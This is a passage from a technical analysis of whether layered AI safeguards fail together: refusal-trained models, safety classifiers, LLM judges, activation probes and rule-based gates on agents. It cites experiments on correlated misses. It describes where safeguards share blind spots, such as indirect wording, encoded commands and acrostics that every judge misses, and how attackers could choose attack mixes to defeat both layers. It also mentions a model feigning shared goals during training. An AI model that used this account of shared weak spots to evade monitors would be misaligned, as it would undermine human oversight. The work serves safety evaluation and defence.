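E[θ] is the failure rate of an average program. It is the same for both teams, so a = b and the first term is the independence product. A variance cannot be negative, so J is never below the product, and it equals the product only if practically all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise J is higher, because one program's failure is evidence of a hard input, which makes the other's failure more likely.

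Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The gap can be far larger when failures are rare. In another of their illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input makes more than 10% of programs fail, and the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. For two such programs, J is 6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 150 times the independence product. Eckhardt and Lee calculate that a system that follows the majority of its programs would need 17 of them to get its failure rate below 10⁻⁹, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

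These results are averages over all pairs of programs that might have been written. A particular pair may never fail on the same input, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that this would not contradict the model, just as two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased.

### Two difficulty functions

A classifier and a refusal-trained model are not two draws from one population. Littlewood and Miller covered such cases in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They allow each program to come from a different development method with its own difficulty function, which replaces the variance with a covariance:

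J = E[θ_A θ_B] = ab + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance can be negative, so J can now be below the independence product. Suppose harmful requests consist of two equally common kinds of attack, and the two safeguards fail independently within each kind. The table gives invented failure rates for the classifier and for two possible models.

| | First kind of attack | Second kind of attack | All requests |
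|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Model with the same weak spot | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Model with the opposite weak spot | 18% | 2% | 10% |

If the model has the same weak spot as the classifier, J = ½(0.01 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.18) = 0.0028. If it has the opposite weak spot, J = ½(0.01 × 0.18 + 0.03 × 0.02) = 0.0012. The overall failure rates are the same in both cases, but J is above the independence product of 0.002 in the first and below it in the second. Three quarters of the requests that the classifier misses are of the second kind, so the model with the same weak spot complies with 14% of the classifier's misses, while the model with the opposite weak spot complies with only 6%.

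If a developer could show that the covariance was negative, the independence product would be a safe upper bound on J. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify that claim in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in one experimental dataset and a negative correlation in another. The negative correlation came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived, and finding it required 13 programs written by one method and 29 by another.

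A pair of safeguards with negative covariance can still fail jointly more often than a pair with positive covariance. Suppose the developer replaced the model with a second classifier that had the same failure rates as the first and failed independently of it within each kind of attack. J would be ½(0.01² + 0.03²) = 0.0005. This is above the independence product of 0.0004 for two classifiers, so the covariance is positive, but it is less than half of the 0.0012 achieved with the opposite model. Littlewood and colleagues similarly argue that two programs built by one good method can outperform a more diverse pair if the second method is much less reliable.

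### A sufficient condition for positive dependence

Theory can supply a positive sign for a particular classifier and model if every harmful request has some level of difficulty and two requirements hold:

- Among requests of equal difficulty, the two safeguards fail independently.
- As difficulty rises, neither safeguard's failure probability falls.

J must then be at least ab. If we draw two harmful requests at random, each safeguard is at least as likely to fail on the harder one. Subtracting the easier request's failure probability from the harder one's therefore gives a difference of at least zero for both the classifier and the model. The product of these two differences is never negative, and its average is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either.

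Association, the strong form of positive dependence defined earlier, extends the result to any number of layers. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) prove in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* that independent variables are associated and that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are associated. Suppose each safeguard's failure depends on the difficulty of the request and on its own bad luck, and that more of either never turns a failure into a success. If the difficulty and each safeguard's luck are all independent of each other, the failures are associated and the lower bound of 0.0004 for the three layers applies.

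The argument also holds when difficulty has several components, such as an unusual language and an elaborate disguise, provided that these are associated with each other and each one makes every safeguard more likely to fail. If higher difficulty also makes each safeguard more likely to score below any given threshold, the argument holds at every pair of thresholds and gives positive quadrant dependence (PQD). The shared-cause model described earlier is a special case with two levels of difficulty.

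Checking the condition for software used to be too expensive. Littlewood and colleagues explain that estimating an input's difficulty requires many independently developed programs, which real projects do not have. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have now made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many programs written to the same specification. If a refusal-trained model samples its answers at random, developers can estimate its failure probability on a request by sending that request repeatedly. They could then check whether the model complies more often with the requests that the classifier misses.

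### What breaks the condition

Specialised safeguards do not meet the second requirement, because a request that is hard for one may be easy for the other. For example, a heavily encoded request may get past the classifier but be unintelligible to the model, which then cannot give a harmful answer. Littlewood and colleagues recommend deliberately choosing two methods that are equally good on average but strong on different classes of input. They add that developers seldom know their methods' strengths well enough to do so.

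When developers do know them, opposite strengths can narrow the bounds on J even if they know nothing about dependence within each kind of attack. With the opposite model in the table, the Fréchet upper bound is 0.01 for the first kind and 0.02 for the second, so J is at most 0.015 overall instead of 0.02. With the other model, the same calculation leaves the bound at 0.02.

Training one safeguard on attacks the other misses can also reverse the sign of the dependence. Suppose the developer starts with the model that shares the classifier's weak spot and trains it on attacks the classifier misses, until it complies with only 1% of the second kind. The model's overall failure rate falls to 1.5%, and J falls to 0.00025, below the new independence product of 0.0003.

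Training both safeguards on the same known failures tends to do the opposite. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off for debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If the developer instead trained both original safeguards until neither failed on the first kind of attack, their failure rates would fall to 1.5% and 9%. J would fall only from 0.0028 to 0.0027, and its ratio to the independence product would rise from 1.4 to 2.

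Direct influence between safeguards breaks the first requirement. If the model receives information that a request has passed the classifier and becomes less cautious as a result, it complies more often with the requests that the classifier missed, even when all requests are equally hard. If this raised its compliance rate on those requests from 10% to 15%, J would rise from 0.002 to 0.003. Influence can also reduce J, for instance if the classifier flags to the model the requests that it only narrowly let through.

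### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence in software is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed its own set of 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a separate, heavily tested program.

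The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected under the independence model. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

The strength of the dependence varied greatly between pairs. The table compares five pairs, each with one program from each university.

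| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed | Highest possible number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 12 | 2,297 and 427 | 1.0 | 1 | 427 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 | 1,149 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 | 2,297 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 | 71 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 | 323 |

Programs 3 and 12 failed together as often as independent programs would, while program 8 failed only when program 20 did. The observed joint failure rates therefore range from the independence product to the upper Fréchet bound. Even where theory correctly predicts positive dependence on average, a developer still has to measure its strength for a particular pair.

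Some joint failures came from similar mistakes. Two programmers overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and the other 37, and the first failed every time the second did. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest, which fits the idea of a shared difficulty function.

Littlewood and colleagues note that three-program systems that decided by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

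Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics blamed the result on casual classroom programming, inadequate testing and a task too small to allow much diversity. They also contrasted the result with that of a UCLA study of six programs, which had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

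Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested for independence, which concerns failures on the same input. Faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs can cause such failures. Knight and Leveson also argued that the study's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that it limited diversity, and that their own programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

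Knight and Leveson's most persuasive evidence is a replication led by NASA. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991) used 20 programs from four universities, and its team included Knight and Kelly. According to the reply, this experiment also found that failures were not independent, although it used development methods close to those of the UCLA study. Careless programming in one experiment is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would weaken the dependence, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that had tested this. They also limited their conclusion to the one application they had studied.

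### Easy inputs, hard inputs and attackers

Since varying difficulty creates dependence, the choice of test inputs affects how dependent two safeguards appear. Suppose the classifier and the model fail independently at 2% and 10%, and a tester doubles the test set by adding crude requests that both always stop. The failure rates halve to 1% and 5%, and J halves to 0.001. But the product of the two rates falls by three quarters to 0.0005, so J is now twice the product. In general, if such easy inputs make up a share e of the enlarged test set, adding them multiplies the ratio of J to the product by 1/(1 − e).

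This effect accounts for most of the dependence in a worked example by Littlewood and colleagues. The average program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently. But on 99% of the inputs, no program fails. Within the remaining 1%, the joint failure rate is only 1.1 times the rate expected under independence.

Pooling can also make dependence negative when each safeguard fails more often on the kinds of request where the other fails less often. In general, for a mixed set of requests, J minus the independence product equals the average of that difference within each kind, plus the covariance of the two safeguards' failure rates across kinds.

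Attackers can change this mix. When the classifier and the model share a weak spot, an attacker who sends only the second kind of attack raises their failure rates to 3% and 18%. This almost doubles J, from 0.0028 to 0.0054, even though the positive dependence disappears once only one kind of attack remains. When the weak spots are opposite, the attacker does best by sending only the first kind, which halves the classifier's failure rate to 1% but raises J by half, from 0.0012 to 0.0018.

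A new kind of attack can reverse the sign of the dependence without any change to the safeguards. Suppose attackers discover a third kind of attack on the system with opposite weak spots, which the classifier misses 30% of the time and the model answers 60% of the time. If it makes up a tenth of harmful requests and the other two kinds share the rest equally, the classifier's failure rate rises to 4.8% and the model's to 15%. J rises to 0.019, well above the new independence product of 0.0072, so the dependence is now positive.

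A developer who has tested each kind of attack separately can bound J without knowing the mix. If the safeguards fail independently within every kind, J cannot exceed the largest product of their failure rates for any one kind. For the original two kinds, this limit is 0.0054 when the safeguards have the same weak spot and 0.0018 when they have opposite weak spots. The limit does not cover untested kinds of attack. An attacker who sent only the third kind would defeat both safeguards 18% of the time.

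## Do classifiers and model judges fail together?

In theory, the dependence between two safeguards can be positive or negative, so developers need measurements from real safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measures it for gates on AI agents. An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for instance by running commands, and a gate checks each action before the agent carries it out. The study covers a rule layer, which compares an action's text with 174 patterns, and judges, which are general-purpose language models that read the action and give a verdict.

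### Two judges, or a judge and a rule layer

Yang collected verdicts on 1,119 labelled actions from three test sets. A gate should block 560 of them, such as commands that destroy data or expose passwords. One rule layer and four judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) assessed every action. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates, so the results do not cover a determined attacker.

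Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions. Both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2% of the total, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions. Both it and Opus missed the same 7 actions, or 1.3% of the total, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

The separate miss rates give both pairs the same Fréchet interval, so only the joint counts show how different they are:

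| Information used | Haiku and Opus | Rule layer and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates only | 0 to 10.5% | 0 to 10.5% |
| Negative dependence | 0 to 1.1% | 0 to 1.4% |
| Positive dependence | 1.1% to 10.5% | 1.4% to 10.5% |
| Exact 95% interval from the joint misses | 3.5% to 7.4% | 0.5% to 2.6% |

For the two judges, the exact interval lies above the independence product, which shows that their failures are positively dependent in these test sets. Knowing only that the dependence is positive would leave the worst-case joint failure rate at 10.5%, but the count of joint failures lowers it to 7.4%. For the rule layer and Opus, the exact interval contains the independence product, so the data do not show whether the dependence is positive or negative. They still lower the worst case to 2.6%, a quarter of the Fréchet upper bound. Both exact intervals would be wider if some of the actions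 were variants of the same threat.

Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it if each had the pair's geometric-mean miss rate. Haiku and Opus together are equivalent to 1.32 such layers, and the rule layer and Opus to 2.06.

### What counts as a miss

Each gate can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. Review neither runs the action nor stops it, so Yang reports every result under two definitions of a miss. The PRIMARY definition counts review as a catch, and the STRICT definition counts it as a miss. Both count a warning as a miss. The right definition for a deployment depends on what happens after an action is sent for review, and the study has no data on that.

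The table gives the failure correlation φ for the four pairs that include the rule layer and the six pairs of judges.

| Pairs | Definition | Median φ | Range of φ | Pairs with significant dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and judge | PRIMARY | 0.002 | −0.038 to 0.041 | 0 of 4 |
| Rule layer and judge | STRICT | 0.014 | −0.025 to 0.051 | 0 of 4 |
| Two judges | PRIMARY | 0.342 | 0.146 to 0.604 | 6 of 6 |
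| Two judges | STRICT | 0.430 | 0.328 to 0.603 | 6 of 6 |

GPT-5.5 accounts for the low end of the judges' PRIMARY range. It sent 47 of the 560 actions for review, so its miss rate rises from 1.4% under PRIMARY to 9.8% under STRICT. Its φ with the other judges is at most 0.253 under PRIMARY and at least 0.328 under STRICT. The PRIMARY figures make GPT-5.5 look more independent than it is. Under PRIMARY, it missed eight actions, and Opus missed six of them. Their φ is only 0.25 because their very different miss rates limit it to 0.35.

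Changing the definition reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that asked for review most often. Combining a rule layer with judges helped under both definitions. The rule layer caught 17 of the 19 actions that all four judges missed under STRICT, and three of the five they all missed under PRIMARY.

A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's STRICT miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed.

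### Is the rule layer independent of the judges?

Yang also ran an equivalence test on the four pairs that include the rule layer. The main margin was set on the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rule layer missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rule layer caught. The ratio is 1 if the judge and the rule layer miss actions independently. To pass, a pair's 90% interval for the ratio had to lie entirely between 0.5 and 2.

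None of the four pairs passed. For three of them, the interval would have been too wide to pass even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. For the rule layer and Sonnet, the interval ran from 0.36 to 1.35. Under STRICT it ran from 0.51 to 1.59, which is inside the margins, but the result was no longer significant after correcting for testing four pairs.

All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to lie between −0.30 and 0.30. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, although their odds ratio was about 8.5. Under the study's plan, such a result disqualified the ±0.30 margin, so Yang concludes only that the study detected no dependence between the rule layer and the judges.

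The near-zero correlations also depend on how the study mixed its test sets. One held-out set covers cloud services, databases and similar systems, which the rules do not target. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in this set (52.9%). It missed about 6% in each of the other two sets, but its developers had tuned the rules on one and added rules in response to the other.

Opus had the opposite weak spot. The published counts and correlations imply that it missed only one of the 87 held-out actions, but 58 of the other 473. If the rule layer and Opus had failed independently within the held-out set and within the remaining actions, they would have missed about

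46 × 1/87 + 29 × 58/473 = 4.1

actions together. The independence product for the whole collection predicts 7.9, and they actually missed 7. Opposite weak spots therefore reduced the number of joint misses, and a tendency to miss the same actions within each group may have raised it again.

Yang's analysis by test set fits this explanation. With the three sets kept separate, the combined odds ratio was above 1 for all four pairs (1.7 to 4.0). None was statistically significant, so chance could have produced them. But a developer whose agents perform only one type of action should not assume the two effects cancel out.

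The held-out set also shows that low dependence does not make a layer effective. If a gate misses 52.9% of dangerous actions independently of a judge, it stops 47.1% of those that get past the judge.

Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 snippets from RedCode-Exec, another team's benchmark of risky code, and the result was less favourable. Under STRICT, the rule layer missed 431 snippets and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The lower Fréchet bound is zero in the running example, but here it is 431 + 336 − 558 = 209, so at least 209 snippets (37%) got past both gates even with the best judge. The number of equivalent independent layers was about midway between its values under complete overlap and under independence. Much of the overlap in misses came from snippets that were difficult for every gate.

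Someone who knows the rules could also write an action that matches none of them. The rule layer would miss all such actions, so both Fréchet bounds would equal the judge's miss rate on them, whatever the dependence had been on the test sets.

### Why judges miss the same actions

One possible explanation, based on the difficulty functions described earlier, is that some actions are hard for every judge. To measure how much of the overlap this accounts for, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many gates missed it, excluding the two judges being compared. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the excess joint misses under PRIMARY and 61.8% under STRICT. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%.

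The shares fell because the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model. The data can't determine which difficulty score is right, so Yang calls the share due to difficulty not identifiable. A better difficulty score might also explain the remaining overlap, so that overlap is not evidence of a shared flaw.

Difficulty explains a much smaller share of the correlation when it is measured another way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measured each question's difficulty by how much the 100 people who had answered it disagreed. If the models had failed independently among questions of similar difficulty, the average φ would have been about 0.06, but it was 0.391. Human disagreement may therefore miss much of what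 makes an input hard for a judge.

Disguised commands do not seem to explain the overlap. Yang marked actions that contained encoded or indirect commands and found that two judges both missed these less often than other actions of equal difficulty. This finding is based on few cases, since no pair of judges missed more than three of the marked actions together.

Some apparent joint misses could also be labelling errors. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, reports a review of 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of the classifier made on safety benchmarks. The review attributed 19.4% of them to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy, with some errors in both groups.

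Label errors at that rate could not explain the dependence between Haiku and Opus. Suppose that 11 of the 59 actions each judge missed were mislabeled harmless actions, the same 11 for both judges. Removing them would leave each judge with 48 misses, 18 of them joint, and φ would fall from 0.43 to 0.32. If the judges' misses were independent, we would still expect only about four joint misses.

### Different developers and shared training

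Using judges from different companies has so far done little to reduce shared failures. Yang added a DeepSeek judge for two of the three test sets, which contain 431 actions that a gate should block. Under STRICT, the DeepSeek judge's φ with the GPT and Claude judges was between 0.40 and 0.50, about as high as for pairs of Claude models. Its φ with the rule layer was 0.06.

Kohli found the same among the nine models. All 36 pairs had positive correlations, from 0.161 to 0.603. The two pairs of models from the same developer had a φ of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different developers. However, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average φ from 0.391 to 0.456. All nine models were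 wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

The gap between same-developer pairs and other pairs was larger on RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two answers. The average φ was 0.44, and φ was 0.109 higher for same-developer pairs than for other pairs. Neither test involved detecting harmful requests. Each model also got about a third of the sentence questions wrong, a far higher error rate than a useful safeguard would have.

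Data on dedicated safety classifiers show similar overlap. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev made 30 confident misses on 267 harmful answers, meaning that it gave those 30 such a low probability of harm that the system did not send them to a stronger judge. Llama-Guard-3 missed 10.9% of the harmful answers overall, so it would have missed about three of those 30 if its errors were independent of Jev's, but it missed 15. WildGuard missed 12.4% overall and 16 of the 30.

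These counts give a φ of about 0.45 for Jev with Llama-Guard-3 and 0.44 for Jev with WildGuard. The exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate of Jev and Llama-Guard-3 is 3.2% to 9.1%, well above the 1.2% expected if their misses were independent. In a separate sample, human annotators identified ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. None of the language models that Lee and colleagues tried as judges, including more capable ones, caught more than one of them.

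The overlap can be much greater for particular kinds of harmful content. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on harmful Chinese text. Every judge missed most of the harmful acrostics, in which particular characters from each line spell out the message, while other failures were specific to one judge. Because each judge missed more than half of the acrostics, any two must have missed some of the same ones. An attacker who sent only acrostics would get past both judges in any pair some of the time.

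Shared training data may matter less than a shared base model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small language models the same safety training. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around that training. Across prompts, the failure rates of two models built on the same base model had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models that shared only their initial training data and 0.779 for models that shared neither. The failures of two judges built on one base model may therefore overlap more than those of two judges trained separately on the same data, although this experiment tested refusal, not classification.

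In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), two classifiers trained on the same examples to read one model's internal activity had a φ of 0.646, only 0.026 above the study's null benchmark.

The correlations that Chang and colleagues report compare two models' failure probabilities on each prompt, so they are also correlations between difficulty functions, not values of φ. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts on average, and their failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.811. If each model's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, φ is 0.811 × 0.1²/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 and J is 0.018. If the standard deviation is 0.25, φ is 0.56 and J is 0.061.

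### Agreement on the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of language models' errors, measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, rather than φ. It uses the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their developers and architectures differed.

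This measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many such questions there are. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If only 10 of those questions overlap but the models give the same wrong answer to all 10, agreement is 100% and φ is zero. If they get the same 100 questions wrong but give the same wrong answer to a third of them, agreement is 33% and φ is 1.

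The measure can't show how often two gates fail together if each gate can only allow or block an action. Whenever both miss a dangerous action, both have allowed it, so their wrong answers always match, however many actions they both miss.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that is closer to φ. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For multiple-choice questions, it treats different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account. When there are only two possible answers and the models give plain verdicts, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency. Calculated on harmful inputs alone, error consistency k determines J once the failure rates are known:

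J = ab + k[(a + b)/2 − ab].

k equals φ when the two failure rates are the same, but not otherwise. In the running example, a k of 0.2 gives J = 0.0136, while a φ of 0.2 gives 0.0104. A developer who reads that two models have a "similarity of 0.2" needs to know which measure the figure refers to.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that language models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. A judge checking a similar model may therefore accept the mistakes they share. Neither the trend toward similar mistakes nor the finding about accurate models gives a value of φ for missed harms, but both are reasons to doubt that dependence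 will disappear as judges improve.

### What can developers assume about these pairs?

For two language-model judges, positive dependence is a reasonable default. Yang found significant positive dependence for all ten pairs when the DeepSeek judge was included, and the results of Kohli and of Lee and colleagues also suggest positive dependence. Knowing only that dependence is positive does not lower the worst case for joint failure. For a rule layer and a judge, the evidence does not support assuming either positive or negative dependence.

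An upper limit on φ would lower the worst case, but the values measured for other judges are too high to help much in the running example, where failure rates of 2% and 10% already limit φ to 0.429. The highest correlation was about 0.60 both in Yang's combined test sets and on Kohli's sentence questions, and some pairs in Yang's study had higher values within a single test set. Even Kohli's average of 0.391 would lower the worst-case J only from 0.02, the Fréchet upper bound, to 0.018.

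For the rule layer and Opus, the exact interval for J corresponds to a φ between −0.09 and 0.11 if we treat the separate miss rates as known. Limiting φ to at most 0.11 would reduce the worst case in the running example from 0.02 to 0.0066. But this limit comes from one pair and one mix of actions. On the held-out set alone, the φ of the rule layer and Sonnet was 0.18, although that figure is based on three joint misses. A developer would have to measure φ for the pair they plan to use, on the actions it will receive.

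Positive quadrant dependence (PQD) is plausible for two judges, but the data test it at very few thresholds. The two definitions of a miss act like two thresholds on a scale of suspicion, because STRICT includes every verdict that PRIMARY counts as a miss, plus review. Pairs of judges were positively dependent under both definitions. PQD also covers a strict threshold on one judge and a lenient one on the other, but the study does not report results for that case. PQD means little for a rule layer of this kind, which gives one of four verdicts rather than a continuous score.

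None of these studies gives a reason to prefer one copula family. The Clayton and Frank copulas can both reproduce the 5.2% joint miss rate of Haiku and Opus exactly, with parameters of about 0.87 and 8.8. If the developer made each judge strict enough to miss only 1% of dangerous actions, the Clayton copula would predict a joint miss rate of 0.46% and the Frank copula 0.08%. The choice is even less certain for a rule layer, because the layer has only a few possible verdicts and many copulas therefore fit the same data equally well.

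## Can anything be assumed about refusal training and the filters around it?

A refusal-trained model, unlike a separate judge, is also the system that the other safeguards protect. Wording that stops the model from recognizing a harmful request may therefore also get past any filter that depends on the model. Some filters use the model's likelihoods, the probabilities it assigns to the words of a request. Others are probes, small classifiers that read its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Developers also fine-tune filters from related models. A filter built from a different model or from fixed rules has less in common with the protected model, but may still fail on the same requests.

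### Refusal and filters on the same requests

To calculate φ between refusal and a filter, testers need to know which requests the model answers and which of those the filter misses. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, collected both for Gemma-4-31B and seven filters, using 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. Four of the filters were separate classifiers that read only the request's text. The other three read Gemma's activations: two probes and Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal state with its average state on known harmful and harmless requests. Each filter was set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests.

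Each request appeared in indirect, direct and blunt wording with the same intent. Karne sent each version to Gemma eight times and counted it as answered if Gemma complied at least once, so refusal's failure rate is higher here than it would be for a single attempt. With direct wording, Gemma answered 71 requests (11%), close to the 10% in the running example. The published catch rates for answered and refused requests give these approximate results for direct wording:

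| Filter | What it reads | Filter's miss rate | J under independence | Observed J | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 12% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 11% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 26% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 23% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 0.35 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 28% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 0.35 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 21% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 0.37 |
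| Attention probe | Activations | 6% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.38 |

All seven filters fail more often on the requests that Gemma answers than on those it refuses. Even for WildGuard, the exact 95% interval for J (1.8% to 4.5%) lies above the independence product. The attention probe has the lowest overall miss rate in the table, but it missed 23 of the 71 answered requests, while WildGuard missed 19.

The filters that read activations depend more on refusal than most of the text classifiers do. The difference is clearer with indirect wording. Gemma answered 340 requests with that wording, and φ was 0.42 to 0.49 for the filters that read activations and 0.08 to 0.31 for the text classifiers.

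A filter from the same family as the protected model was not necessarily more dependent on it. Karne repeated the test of the text classifiers with Qwen3-32B as the protected model. With indirect wording, Qwen3Guard's φ was about 0.13 with Qwen3-32B and 0.30 with Gemma.

Karne attributes much of the overlap to how openly a request states its harmful aim. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones, and every filter also flagged fewer requests as the wording became less blunt. Karne then left the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction associated with blunt wording. With this shift, Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of the requests that Gemma answered, up from 26%. This was one intervention on one filter, and Karne treats the result as consistent with the explanation rather than as proof.

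Indirect wording is therefore harder for both safeguards, and the mix of wordings in a test affects φ. For refusal and WildGuard, φ is about 0.15 with direct wording and 0.16 with indirect wording, but about 0.37 when all three wordings are pooled.

Training can reduce the shared weakness. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. The fine-tuned filter caught 89% of new indirect requests that Gemma answers, up from 24%.

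Adding a second filter did not reliably reduce the number of missed requests, partly because each filter also flags harmless ones. Of 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. Adding WildGuard reduced this to 108 but nearly doubled the share of harmless requests flagged, from 1% to 1.8%. With stricter flagging thresholds that kept this share at 1%, the pair missed 163. Independent filters with the same miss rates would have missed 149, so dependence explains only a small part of the pair's misses.

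### Filters that use the protected model

A probe can share many failures with refusal but few with another filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters Anthropic uses to protect its Claude models against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper compares a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations with two classifiers fine-tuned from other Anthropic models, using about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to defeat the safeguards.

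Spearman's rho was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two classifiers. Rank correlation is weak evidence about joint misses at strict thresholds, but in a direct test, combining the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers' scores. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe will duplicate every other filter just because it reads the protected model. These results do not give φ between Claude's refusals and the filters, because Cunningham and colleagues report attacks on the combined system without a separate failure rate for refusal.

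The way filters are connected also determines which bounds apply. In Anthropic's production system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. A harmful exchange gets through the filters if either one misses it, because the classifier checks only what the probe sends on. The bounds on joint failure therefore do not apply to this pair, as with the two-step system described earlier. An analyst can treat the whole sequence as one filter, measure its failure rate a, and then examine how its failures depend on refusal.

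Developers can also design one filter to cover another's weakness. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the first could catch attempts to get around the second. Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that got past both, and replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design and two in 226,000 on the new one. The new design's rate was about half as high, but the counts are so small that chance could explain the difference.

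### Does another kind of training add another layer?

Developers can also train one model in several ways and hope that each method covers the others' failures. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai consider seven methods for making AI systems safe and seven conditions under which they might fail. One condition is that a model pretends during training to share its developers' goals. Another is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

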